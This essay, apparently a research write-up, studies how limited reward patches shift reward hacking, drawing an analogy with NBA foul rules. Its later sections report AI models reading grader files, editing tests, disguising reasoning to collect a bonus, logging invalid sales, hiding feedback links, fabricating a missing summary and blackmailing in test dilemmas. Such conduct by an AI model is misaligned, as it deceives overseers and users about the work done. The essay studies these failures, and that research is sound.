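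Another check is to compare how often a team is fouled in and out of the bonus, which requires no foul labels or list of shooters. Fox Sports reported that in 2015–16 the Clippers drew 18.6 team fouls per 48 minutes outside the bonus and 27.3 in it. That gap was the largest since at least 1998, mainly because of DeAndre Jordan; the typical gap was about two fouls. Measuring the gap separately before and after the two-minute mark would show whether opponents were still fouling teams with a poor free-throw shooter unusually often, even if they had learned to make the fouls look accidental.

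## How a limited patch changes what an AI system is rewarded for

It is hard to specify exactly what an NBA coach is trying to maximise, because he cares about the score, the clock and his players' fouls all at once. Developers who train an AI system by reinforcement learning define the reward themselves, so in simple cases they can work out before training which behaviour would get the most reward after a patch.

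Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the system observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot that learns to put away a mug. It gets positive rewards for actions that bring the mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. Training adjusts the robot's policy towards whatever earns the most total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a reward one step away counts for 95% of its value, and one two steps away for about 90%. The optimal policy has the highest expected discounted total. Training doesn't always find that policy, so it indicates which way training pushes a system, but not exactly where the system will end up.

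### The patch as a formula

Write R(s, a, s′) for the reward when the system takes action *a* in state *s* and arrives in state *s′*. A scoped patch replaces it with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − *c* × [*b* in *W*],

where *c* is the penalty and the bracket equals 1 if the system performs the named behaviour *b* inside the window *W*, and 0 otherwise. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, similarly write a repaired reward as the old one plus a correction. In a scoped patch, the correction is −*c* inside the window and zero everywhere else.

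Over a whole run, the patch lowers a policy's value by *c* times the discounted number of times it performs *b* inside *W*. It never raises the value of anything. Gaming outside the window earns exactly what it earned before, and becomes the best option only if something above it has fallen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cleaning robot has three possible policies, and that its designers add a penalty of 5 for hiding dirt late in the run:

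| Policy | Reward before the patch | Reward after the patch | Rooms really cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean properly | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Hide the dirt early | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Hide the dirt late | 12 | 7 | 0 |

The patch stops the robot from hiding dirt late, but its best policy is now to hide the dirt early. This is a minimal example of Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy. If early hiding had been worth 9, the same patch would have made proper cleaning the best policy. With a penalty of only 0.5, late hiding would still have been the best policy, because it would have been worth 11.5.

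### Windows in time and lists of forbidden acts

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a patch on a robot much like this one. The robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt scores as well as delivering it to the bin. When Osei trained the robot on the sensor's score alone, it covered two cells and delivered nothing.

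Osei then added two penalties of 2 points each. One applied whenever the robot covered dirt. The other applied only at the last of the run's 40 steps, if the robot was still carrying dirt. The first is a forbidden act, and the second is a time window one step long. Between them they account for every way the sensor can be wrong:

| What happens to a unit of dirt | Sensor score | Deliveries | Penalties |
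|---|---|---|---|
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot picks it up and delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot picks it up and never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the sensor score equals deliveries plus penalties. The patched robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. Its sensor score was 3, so it must have ended the run carrying a third unit.

The penalties were only part of the reason the patched robot did better. It also trained for 800 runs instead of 500, and half of each batch of training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer data overwrote the demonstrations in the robot's memory, and its deliveries fell back towards the unpatched level. The penalties made covering unprofitable, but the robot still had to find the longer route to the bin, and it seems to have needed the extra training and demonstrations to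 do so.

The robot picked up the third unit even though it incurred the penalty meant to prevent this. Its inputs are the grid, its position and whether it is carrying dirt. They don't include a clock, so it can't distinguish the last step from any other. Discounting also weakens the penalty. Osei used a γ of 0.95, so a penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away counts for 2 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.98, which is less than the 1 point the robot gets immediately for picking up the dirt. Incomplete training could also explain the result.

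A system that can observe the clock is in the same position as the coach in the twelve-minute model. If it can use an exploit only once in a run, it moves that use to before the patched window. It keeps using an exploit available at every step wherever the patch doesn't apply, so total use falls. Discounting makes exploits less likely to cluster just before the window, because earlier rewards count for more.

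If a patch penalises only certain acts, an AI system may switch to others that exploit the same reward. Suppose Osei had penalised only covering. The robot could still have raised its score by picking up dirt and never delivering it, but only once, because it has to empty itself at the bin before it can pick up more. With enough time, its best policy would be to deliver three units and keep the fourth. Even an incomplete list of penalties would therefore have removed most of the gaming in this grid, because the robot can do so few things with dirt.

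### Thresholds

Developers can also penalise a quantity once it passes a certain level. Suppose a language model's grader adds 1 point per 100 words, and the model can write at most 900 words. It scores highest by writing 900 words every time. Its developers then subtract a fixed number of points from any answer over 500 words.

If the penalty is 2 points, a 900-word answer still scores 7 and a 500-word answer only 5, so the model keeps writing 900 words. If the penalty is 5 points, the 900-word answer scores 4, and the best length becomes exactly 500 words. This boundary concentration requires only that the grader score longer answers higher all the way up to the limit, whereas the same effect for fouls before the two-minute mark requires special assumptions. A question that needs 80 words also gets a 500-word answer, because the patch doesn't change the rewards for answers below the limit.

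Tax economists would call the fixed penalty a notch. The developers could instead use a kink, subtracting 2 points for every 100 words beyond 500. Each extra 100 words would then lose the model a net 1 point, so it would have no reason to jump far past the threshold and would still write 500 words. If it can't control its length exactly, it does better to aim a little lower under the notch, because a few extra words could lose it 5 points there but only a fraction of a point under the kink.

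### Regions and loops

A system can leave a region and come back, which it can't do with a stretch of time. If designers penalise a robot for hiding dirt in the kitchen, it can hide the dirt in the hall instead, provided it can carry it there. Each extra step delays the reward, so the robot's best hiding place is just outside the kitchen door. A penalty limited to one region therefore encourages the system to move its gaming elsewhere and concentrate it near the boundary.

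A bonus for entering a region creates a new problem because the robot can collect it repeatedly. In the formula, a bonus is a penalty with a negative *c*. Suppose the robot has been avoiding the kitchen, so its designers give it 1 point each time it enters and deduct nothing when it leaves. The robot can then step in and out repeatedly, earning an average of 0.5 points per step. If cleaning the kitchen earns 10 points, the robot can match that in 20 steps at the door and then keep going.

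Discounting doesn't necessarily remove the problem. With a γ of 0.95, the loop is worth 1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about 10.3 points. If finishing the cleaning ends the run, the loop is still worth more than finishing a 10-point job immediately.

In the best-known historical case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a system to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). According to their account, quoted in slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, in the first experiments they rewarded the system for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting rewards while it headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back.

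*Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, describes a similar failure with a football-playing robot. A robot rewarded for reaching the ball as well as for scoring may "vibrate" against the ball and never shoot.

Klassen reduces the bicycle to a short line of positions. Each move loses 1 point, a move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. One move forward and one back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so a rider who goes back and forth forever can earn more than one who reaches the goal. The fix is to subtract 3 points for each move backwards. The same two moves then earn 2 − 4 = −2 points, which is what they would earn without the bonus.

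### Bonuses that cancel

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general version of this repair. The designers give every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be a rough guess at how close it is to the goal. They then add to the reward for each step

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, sets out the theorem and its conditions. A bonus of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Apart from simple rescaling of the reward, any other form of bonus on individual steps changes the best policy in at least one environment.

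Without discounting, it is easy to see why no loop pays. Going from A to B to C and back to A earns

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. With discounting, the terms cancel along the whole path. For a system that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

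The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), which the second removes, and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂), which the third removes, and so on. As long as the potentials stay within fixed limits, the last term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on where the system started, so the system's actions can't change it. If the task has an end, a standard way to keep the guarantee is to set the potential of every final state to zero, because the system could otherwise gain by choosing where to finish.

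At the kitchen door, let the potential be 1 inside and 0 outside. With a γ of 0.95, entering now earns 0.95, leaving costs 1, and each step spent inside costs 0.05. The table gives the total discounted bonus for a robot that starts outside:

| Rule | Stay outside | Enter and stay | Go in and out for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for entering | 0 | 1 | 10.26 |
| +1 for entering, −1 for leaving | 0 | 1 | 0.51 |
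| Potential-based bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second rule removes most of the reward for looping, but a little remains because the penalty for leaving comes one step after the bonus for entering and so counts for less. The factor γ in the theorem corrects for that delay.

A time limit doesn't have to break the guarantee. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time, according to Bahrpeyma. The reward must add a state's potential at the time the system arrives, then subtract that same amount when it leaves. Designers could switch on a bonus for the kitchen halfway through a run, provided they also subtracted the correct amount when the robot left. The problem at the door arose because the robot was rewarded for crossing in one direction without a matching deduction in the other.

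### Why a safe bonus can't remove an old exploit

The cancellation applies to every policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the order of all policies stays the same whatever potential the designers choose, even a wrong one. For the three cleaning policies in the first table, a starting potential of 3 would lower the values from 10, 11 and 12 to 7, 8 and 9, so hiding the dirt late would still come first.

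A patch with this guarantee creates no new exploit, but it can't remove one that was already optimal. For example, the training reward for Osei's unpatched robot already included a potential-based bonus that guided the robot towards the dirt and, once it was carrying some, towards the bin. The robot covered the dirt anyway, because the sensor's score rewarded covering it. To stop that, Osei needed a penalty that changed the ranking of policies, which a penalty of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) can't do.

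The bicycle's circles were a different kind of exploit, because only the added bonus rewarded riding in circles, not the original task. Replacing that bonus with a potential-based one removes the reason for the behaviour. Designers therefore need to know whether an exploit comes from the task reward or from something they added later, since the theorem helps only in the second case. A potential-based bonus can also speed up learning when the best policy is already the intended one but is hard to find.

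### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether a reward can mislead a system at all. Let J₁(π) be the expected total that policy π earns under one reward, and J₂(π) its total under another. The two rewards are hackable with respect to each other if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

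If the first is what the designers want and the second is what they wrote, the system can raise its score by switching from π′ to π, even though it then does worse at the real job.

Their example is also a cleaning robot, whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. The owner's values and the robot's points are then a hackable pair, because the robot scores higher by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the robot gets a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. The robot may still ignore the kitchen, but it can never raise its score by making the house worse for the owner.

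A scoped patch rarely passes this test. Two policies that never trigger the patch keep their old values, so if the old reward ranked them wrongly, the new one does too. In the first table, the patch makes late hiding score below proper cleaning, but early hiding still scores above it. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the system can choose among all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

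A reward that fails the test is hackable, but as Skalse and colleagues point out, that doesn't guarantee that hacking will occur. The definition counts every misranked pair, however unlikely the system is to find it. It also counts very good behaviour that scores badly, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. A designer who can restrict the system to a small, known set of policies has a much easier task. If early hiding had been worth 9 in the first table, the patch would have left no misranked pair among the three policies.

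### Caps and boundaries

Designers can also cap a behaviour instead of penalising it. Suppose a system can earn 10 points a run by doing the task as intended, or 14 points by using an exploit eight times. Its designers allow an average of two uses per run. The system can stay within the limit by using the exploit eight times in a quarter of its runs and doing the task as intended in the rest. It then averages two uses and 11 points per run.

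A policy that averages fewer than two uses can't be the best one, because the system could replace a few of its runs with the 14-point policy, score more on average and still stay within the cap. Total reward and the number of forbidden acts are both averages over the system's runs, so mixing two policies gives a weighted average of each quantity. The best policy therefore averages exactly the allowed number of uses whenever the cap is binding, meaning that the system would score more without the cap. If the designers had allowed ten uses, the cap would have had no effect.

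If a penalty instead subtracts *c* from the reward for each use of the exploit, the exploiting policy earns 14 − 8*c* and the honest one earns 10. The system does best to exploit in every run if *c* is below 0.5, and in no run if *c* is above 0.5. With only these two policies to mix, the penalty ends either all of the gaming or none of it, while the cap leaves exactly as much as it allows.

The best policy can also stop short of a cap. If each run is limited to eight forbidden acts and each use of the exploit takes three, the policy can use the exploit only twice, for a total of six acts. The NBA's six-foul limit also applies to each game separately, and a player normally wants to stop at five.

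A system that reaches the limit set by a cap isn't necessarily doing harm, and with a good measure the designers can work out how much gaming the cap still allows. In Osei's grid, the sensor score equals deliveries plus penalised acts, so with a cap of *K* acts per run, the number of deliveries is at least the sensor score minus *K*. If the cap is one, a robot that scores 4 must have delivered at least three units. It still has a reason to cover the fourth, because that is quicker than carrying it to the bin.

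## What happens when AI rewards are patched

Researchers can calculate which behaviour earns the most reward after a patch, but they need experiments to find out whether trained systems exploit the patch's edge. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured what happened after developers corrected a reward, closed a loophole or trained a model against one kind of misbehaviour. Most found less gaming overall, but none measured how often it occurred at different distances from a boundary.

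### Repairing a reward from comparisons

The best evidence that targeted fixes can work comes from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose method uses human judgements to learn where a reward needs correcting and by how much. The designers supply a reward that may be flawed, and a reference policy, which is some existing way of doing the task and needn't be a good one. The method then repeats four steps:

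1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run both the trained policy and the reference policy, and pair up their runs.
3. Ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit a correction to all the answers so far, add it to the original reward, and start again.

The fitting step assumes that people choose between runs according to the Bradley–Terry model. If the runs are truly worth R₁ and R₂ points, a person prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)). This probability is 50% for equally good runs and 88% when the first is 2 points better.

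Many corrections can fit the same answers. Suppose the original reward gives 12 points to a robot that hides dirt and 10 to one that cleans, but the person prefers the cleaning. Either adding 3 points to cleaning or taking 3 from hiding would fix the order. The method favours taking points from hiding, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that scores bad behaviour too highly. It discourages corrections to both runs in pairs that the original reward ranked correctly, and to the preferred run in pairs that it ranked wrongly. This discouragement weakens over the rounds, in case the original reward instead scored good behaviour too low.

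The result resembles a scoped patch whose window is learned from data. It also defends against Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy problem. If the policy switches to a new exploit after one correction, the next round of comparisons includes that exploit, and the person can reject it if they recognise it, even if the designers didn't foresee it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first concerns regret, the total amount by which the policies fall short of the best one over *T* rounds. Regret grows roughly in proportion to √*T*, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles the total regret and halves the average per round. The proof assumes that a run's true value is a weighted sum of known features and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also requires the method to compare other pairs of policies when those would be much more informative.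 The experiments left out this extra exploration, so the first guarantee doesn't cover them.

The second guarantee does apply to the simpler version. Once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This assumes that every pair of runs the two policies can produce is judged without error, and that the correction fits all of those judgements. The repaired reward is then unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, but only for a choice between those two policies, so it could still misrank a third.

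The experiments used four simulated tasks with known flaws in their rewards:

| Task | Flaw in the original reward | What the trained policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | Rewarded average speed | Automated cars blocked an on-ramp so that others couldn't join |
| Insulin treatment | Put the cost of treatment first | Sacrificed the patient's health to save money |
| Pandemic rules | Left out the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict rules when few people were infected |
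| Watering tomatoes | Counted tomatoes that only looked watered | Visited a sprinkler that made them look watered |

After two corrections, the method did much better than every alternative in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, the traffic task, it matched the best alternative, which learned a reward from scratch. By the end, it had matched or beaten every alternative in all four tasks and beaten the reference policies too.

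These results support shrinkage because the researchers scored each policy by the true reward, which falls whenever a policy games the task in any way. A policy that had switched exploits would not have scored well. However, the researchers simulated the judgements from the true reward. The simulated judge made random errors, but an exploit could never systematically fool it, as it might fool a person. Each result also averages only three training runs.

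The researchers then trained policies on the repaired rewards for longer. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually declined in the insulin task. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction that a patch can fail once a system searches harder, although a lower score doesn't by itself show that the policy found a new exploit.

### Closing one loophole at a time

To test for substitution, researchers can close one loophole and see whether a system uses the others more. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, came close to doing this with 13 language models that did multi-step tasks with files and code. The models could cheat by reading the grader's notes, editing the tests or inventing intermediate results. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain identifiers. It found a grader's file that already listed them and copied the answer.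 When Thaman removed that file, o3 searched the log without cheating.

Thaman applied four defences separately and then together:

| Defence | Runs with an exploit | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Less access to files | 4.1% | 2.4 |
| Random changes to intermediate outputs | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Stricter, better-protected grading | 3.8% | 2.7 |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% | 2.1 |
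| All four | 0.8% | 5.7 |

The four defences' separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, more than the 5.7-point reduction from using all four together. This suggests that the defences overlapped, each blocking some exploits that another would also have blocked, and that most models didn't simply switch to another loophole when one closed. If they had, each defence alone would have achieved little, and the four together would have achieved more than the sum of their separate effects. The share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so models that lost a shortcut could usually do the work.

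These totals could still hide some switching, because they don't separate the kinds of exploit that remained. Thaman also tested finished models, whereas a model that trained for thousands of runs against the same defences would have more chances to find gaps in them.

The low rates also depended on the tasks being fairly easy to do honestly. Thaman made the tasks harder without changing the loopholes, so that a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. In the twelve-minute model, a coach stopped fouling when ordinary defence became his best option. Making an AI's task harder makes honest work a worse option, so a safeguard that looks sufficient on easy tasks may fail on hard ones. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

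The patch on Osei's cleaning robot halved its gaming, from two covered units of dirt to one undelivered unit. The remaining unit could be a small case of switching, but the comparison uses one grid layout and one final run for each robot, so the change could also be due to chance.

Developers can also tell a finished model not to use an exploit. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tried this in eight settings. In one, a sales agent is short of its target on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. In two others, a programming problem includes a test that expects a wrong answer, so a model can pass every test only by writing incorrect code.

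An instruction forbidding the exact exploit reduced gaming in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rarely gamed in the first place. Invalid sales fell almost to zero, but the programming exploits fell much less. Some of the forbidden gaming therefore continued, which is unsurprising because the instruction carried no penalty. The researchers measured only the forbidden exploit, so the test can't show whether models switched to another. They also expect such instructions to work less well in real use, where developers don't know every exploit in advance.

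An exploit count can also fall because the gaming has become harder to recognise. Shihab, Akter and Sharma report in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) that their countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests. Their automatic detectors found 81.7% of the cases experts had labelled. A count based on those detectors would miss nearly a fifth of the hacking, and more if the countermeasures pushed systems towards kinds of hacking the detectors miss.

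### A bonus that depends on the first token

The clearest case of a trained system getting round a limited change to its reward involves models that can either reason at length or answer immediately. Long reasoning is expensive, so developers offer a bonus for correct answers without it. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, studied this scheme:

| Type of response | Correct | Wrong |
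|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Without reasoning | 2 | −1 |

The training program classifies each response by its first token (a word or part of one). If that token is the marker that ends the reasoning section, the program treats the response as an immediate answer. But the model can write the marker first and then reason anyway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is right 80% of the time when it reasons and 50% when it doesn't. Open reasoning earns an average of 0.8 points. An immediate answer earns 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points. Disguised reasoning earns the most, at 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 points.

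Gan and colleagues looked for words typical of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", in responses the program had classed as immediate answers. These words appeared in 3.9% of such responses after 100 training steps, 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500. This is substitution, because the model had learned to collect the bonus while still reasoning.

They then added a second patch, a length limit for immediate answers. For each question, the limit was twice the average length of the final solutions in responses with open reasoning, not counting the reasoning itself. An immediate answer over the limit earned −2 points whether or not it was correct. In the example above, this makes open reasoning the best choice whenever disguised reasoning would be too long. After 500 steps, reasoning words appeared in only 5.1% of immediate answers.

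A single token limit for all questions is easier to evade. Suppose an easy question takes 100 tokens to answer immediately and 900 with reasoning, while a hard one takes 1,200 tokens to answer immediately. A limit of 1,200 leaves room for disguised reasoning on the easy question, but a limit of 500 penalizes an immediate answer to the hard one. Gan and colleagues found more disguised reasoning in models trained with a single limit, but another team had trained those models by a somewhat different method, so the limit may not be the only cause.

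With the new limit, the model's immediate answers averaged 837 tokens. The average doesn't show whether many of them stopped just below the limit for their question. A model that had learned roughly where the limit was could still do a little reasoning and stay under it.

### Answer lengths near a penalty

Length penalties offer a better chance of finding answers clustered near a boundary, because researchers can measure every answer's distance from the limit. A common version comes from DAPO, a 2025 method for training language models to reason. An answer loses nothing up to a soft limit, then the penalty grows steadily to 1 point at a hard limit.

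In tax terms, this is a kink. With a soft limit of 2,048 tokens and a hard limit of 4,096, every 100 tokens past the soft limit lower the score by about 0.05 points. If a correct answer scores 1 point more than a wrong one, another 100 tokens raise the expected score only if they increase the chance of being correct by more than about 5 percentage points. Answers should gather at 2,048 tokens on questions where more writing helps, but by less than that amount. Where more writing doesn't help at all, the score gives no incentive to approach the soft limit.

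*MedPsy* (2026) describes medical language models trained with these two limits. Their average answer stayed well below 2,048 tokens for almost all of training. The share of answers that reached the hard limit fell from 2–3% in the first tenth of training to at most about 0.1% by the end. In a comparison without the penalty, 0.16–0.74% still reached it, so the penalty probably accounts for only part of the fall. The penalty mainly removed very long answers. The low average doesn't rule out a cluster of answers near 2,048 tokens on hard questions, but there is no sign of one.

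Another medical model, *Gazal-R1* (2025), became far too brief under a similar penalty. Its average answer shrank from about 1,428 tokens to 245, which its developers describe as a collapse, before recovering to 465. A model that had learned to write as much as the penalty allowed would have stayed near the limit.

The best hint of movement towards a limit comes from *DLER* (2025), where training cut off answers that were too long. The model quickly learned to write less, then gradually wrote more "to fully exploit the target token budget". A cut-off works like a notch because an answer one token too long may lose all its reward, so lengths should rise towards the limit if longer reasoning helps. But the pattern is in the average length during training, and using the permitted space to solve more problems isn't gaming. In *PAEC* (2026), a 3,072-token cut-off truncated about a tenth of answers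 early in training and fewer later. That shows the model adapting to the limit, but not how close to it the shortened answers ended up.

A convincing test would count how many of a model's answers fall just below a limit, then count how many fall in the same range when the same model has no limit. No published study appears to have done this, so there is still no direct evidence that trained AI systems concentrate their answers just below limits.

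### Training on cases and training on reasons

A patch can also have little effect outside the situations it covers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Misbehaviour fell to about 3% when the training examples also explained the values behind the good behaviour, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

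But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such cases. The model almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The misbehaviour persisted outside the patch's scope rather than moving to its edge, since the audits didn't find that the training had made misbehaviour elsewhere more common. But the audits also didn't sort situations by how closely they resembled the training cases, so they couldn't have revealed a cluster just outside those cases.

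Training on a different set of examples generalised better. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the AI has nothing to gain by misbehaving. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model did better in the audits. The quality of the reasoning also mattered. As a last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour on the test was 19% instead of about 1%.

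In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents. This suggests that the same narrow training can affect a model's other behavior differently, depending on what the model has already learned about the reasons for that training.

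Gaming also spreads beyond the tasks where training encourages it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which had used many maths and programming problems. Gaming rose by between 32% and 170% across the pairs. On average, it rose by 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others.

Most of the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* trained models to imitate examples instead of rewarding them for outcomes. Kutasov and colleagues saw similar effects with reinforcement learning, but they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game a task that rewards gaming. Their results show how well a lesson generalises when nothing else in training works against it. A model with a scoped patch is in a harder position, because its reward still favours gaming everywhere outside the window.

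### The missing experiment

To find out whether trained systems cheat just outside the steps a patch covers, researchers should vary only which steps are penalised, then measure how often systems cheat at each distance from the step where the penalty begins. They could start with a 40-step task in which the system can see the clock and can cheat at any step. One group of systems would train without a penalty. Others would train with the same penalty on the last 5, 10 or 20 steps. All groups should get the same data and amount of training, both of which differed in Osei's comparison.

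The table gives invented results for a penalty on the last 10 steps, in exploits per 100 steps:

| Steps | No penalty | Persistence | Relocation spread evenly | Boundary concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| 11–20 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| 21–30 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| 31–40 (penalised) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the boundary would provide a further check. If the penalty covered the last 20 steps instead, a cluster caused by the boundary would move to steps 11–20. A cluster that stayed in the same place whenever those steps were unpenalized would have some other cause, just as the bonus might explain a cluster in the play-by-play test of NBA fouls.

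The researchers could then vary the conditions from the twelve-minute model one at a time to see which ones a cluster depends on. They could allow unlimited exploits in some runs and only three in others, hide the clock, or make an exploit worth more in later steps.

The same design would work for language models. Researchers could train copies of one model with length penalties that begin at 500, 1,000 or 2,000 tokens, and another copy with no penalty, then give them all the same questions. If 10% of the unpenalised model's answers are between 900 and 1,000 tokens long, compared with 15% for the model whose penalty begins at 1,000, the extra 5 percentage points are the bunching. About 700 answers from each model would usually be enough to detect that difference. But answers from one model share its quirks, so the researchers would have to train several models for each limit, which is the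 expensive part. They would also need to check the extra answers for padding, since a model that uses 950 tokens because the question needs them isn't gaming the penalty.

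## Where the comparison between basketball and AI fails

Until someone runs that experiment, predictions about how AI systems behave near the boundary of a patch rest on theory and on comparisons with people, such as coaches who foul with 2:01 left. But basketball and AI training differ in what the rule-makers want, what information coaches and AI systems have about the boundary, how many ways there are to cheat, how far the effects of a penalty spread, and who reacts to the gaming. Most of these differences make gaming near a boundary less likely in AI, but the greater number of ways to cheat makes substitution, meaning a switch to another form of gaming, more likely.

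### What the rule-makers want

The NBA's owners chose to leave part of the strategy legal, so a cluster of fouls just before the two-minute mark would be a side effect they had accepted. Designers who penalise a cleaning robot for hiding dirt late in a run don't want it to hide dirt early either, so their patch has failed if the robot hides dirt just before the penalty begins.

The designers' intentions don't change the robot's incentives, but they do affect when the penalty applies. Designers who want to eliminate a behaviour have no reason to limit the penalty to a two-minute window, and will usually penalise every case they can detect. AI rewards should therefore have fewer boundaries to exploit than a rulebook whose changes need a two-thirds vote of team owners.

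AI developers also compromise. Penalizing every long answer would spoil the ones that need to be long, so developers set a limit and accept some padding below it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar choice about the Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave. No one can override a small set of its rules, but users and developers can change the rest. OpenAI wants to restrict intellectual freedom only where it considers a rule necessary, so some of its boundaries are as deliberate as the NBA's.

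### Knowing where the boundary is

A coach who read the league's announcement in July 2016 could plan to foul with 2:01 left on opening night without having tried it before. But training shifts a policy only towards behaviour that the system has tried and been rewarded for. The system may also be unable to tell which steps are penalised. Osei's cleaning robot, for example, had no clock among its inputs.

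Suppose a run has 40 steps, a system can gain 1 extra point by cheating at any of them, and its designers penalise cheating in the last ten. Ignore discounting. A system that can see the clock cheats 30 times and then stops, provided the penalty is more than 1 point. A system that can't see the clock has to treat every step alike. A quarter of the steps carry the penalty, so each act of cheating costs it a quarter of the penalty on average:

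| Penalty | Average gain per act without a clock | Acts of cheating with a clock | Acts of cheating without a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 | 30 | 40 |
| 5 points | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 30 | 0 |

When the larger penalty applies to only ten of the 40 steps, the system stops cheating in all 40. With the smaller penalty, it cheats even in the ten penalized steps. It never cheats more at the boundary of those steps than elsewhere, because it doesn't distinguish them from the others.

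Long training can gradually remove this protection if the system can detect any sign of where the boundary is. The language model that wrote the end-of-reasoning marker and then kept reasoning learned to do so by trial and error within 500 training steps. A model that can reason about its rules or recognise a test can also work out where a boundary lies before it is ever penalised, which brings it closer to the coach's position.

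### How many ways there are to cheat

Players can foul a centre in a limited number of ways, and referees know them all. An AI system usually has many more ways to get a high score from a program that grades its work, because the program checks only a few signs that the work is good.

The tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues illustrate the range of possible gaming. Besides the sales agent and the faulty programming tests, they include a customer-service setting in which a model can protect its ratings by not sending the feedback link to angry customers. In another, an email assistant can tell its user to ignore a message that recommends a better assistant. In a data-entry setting, one of the task files is empty, but the scoring program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read that program and then made up a summary of the article missing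 from the file.

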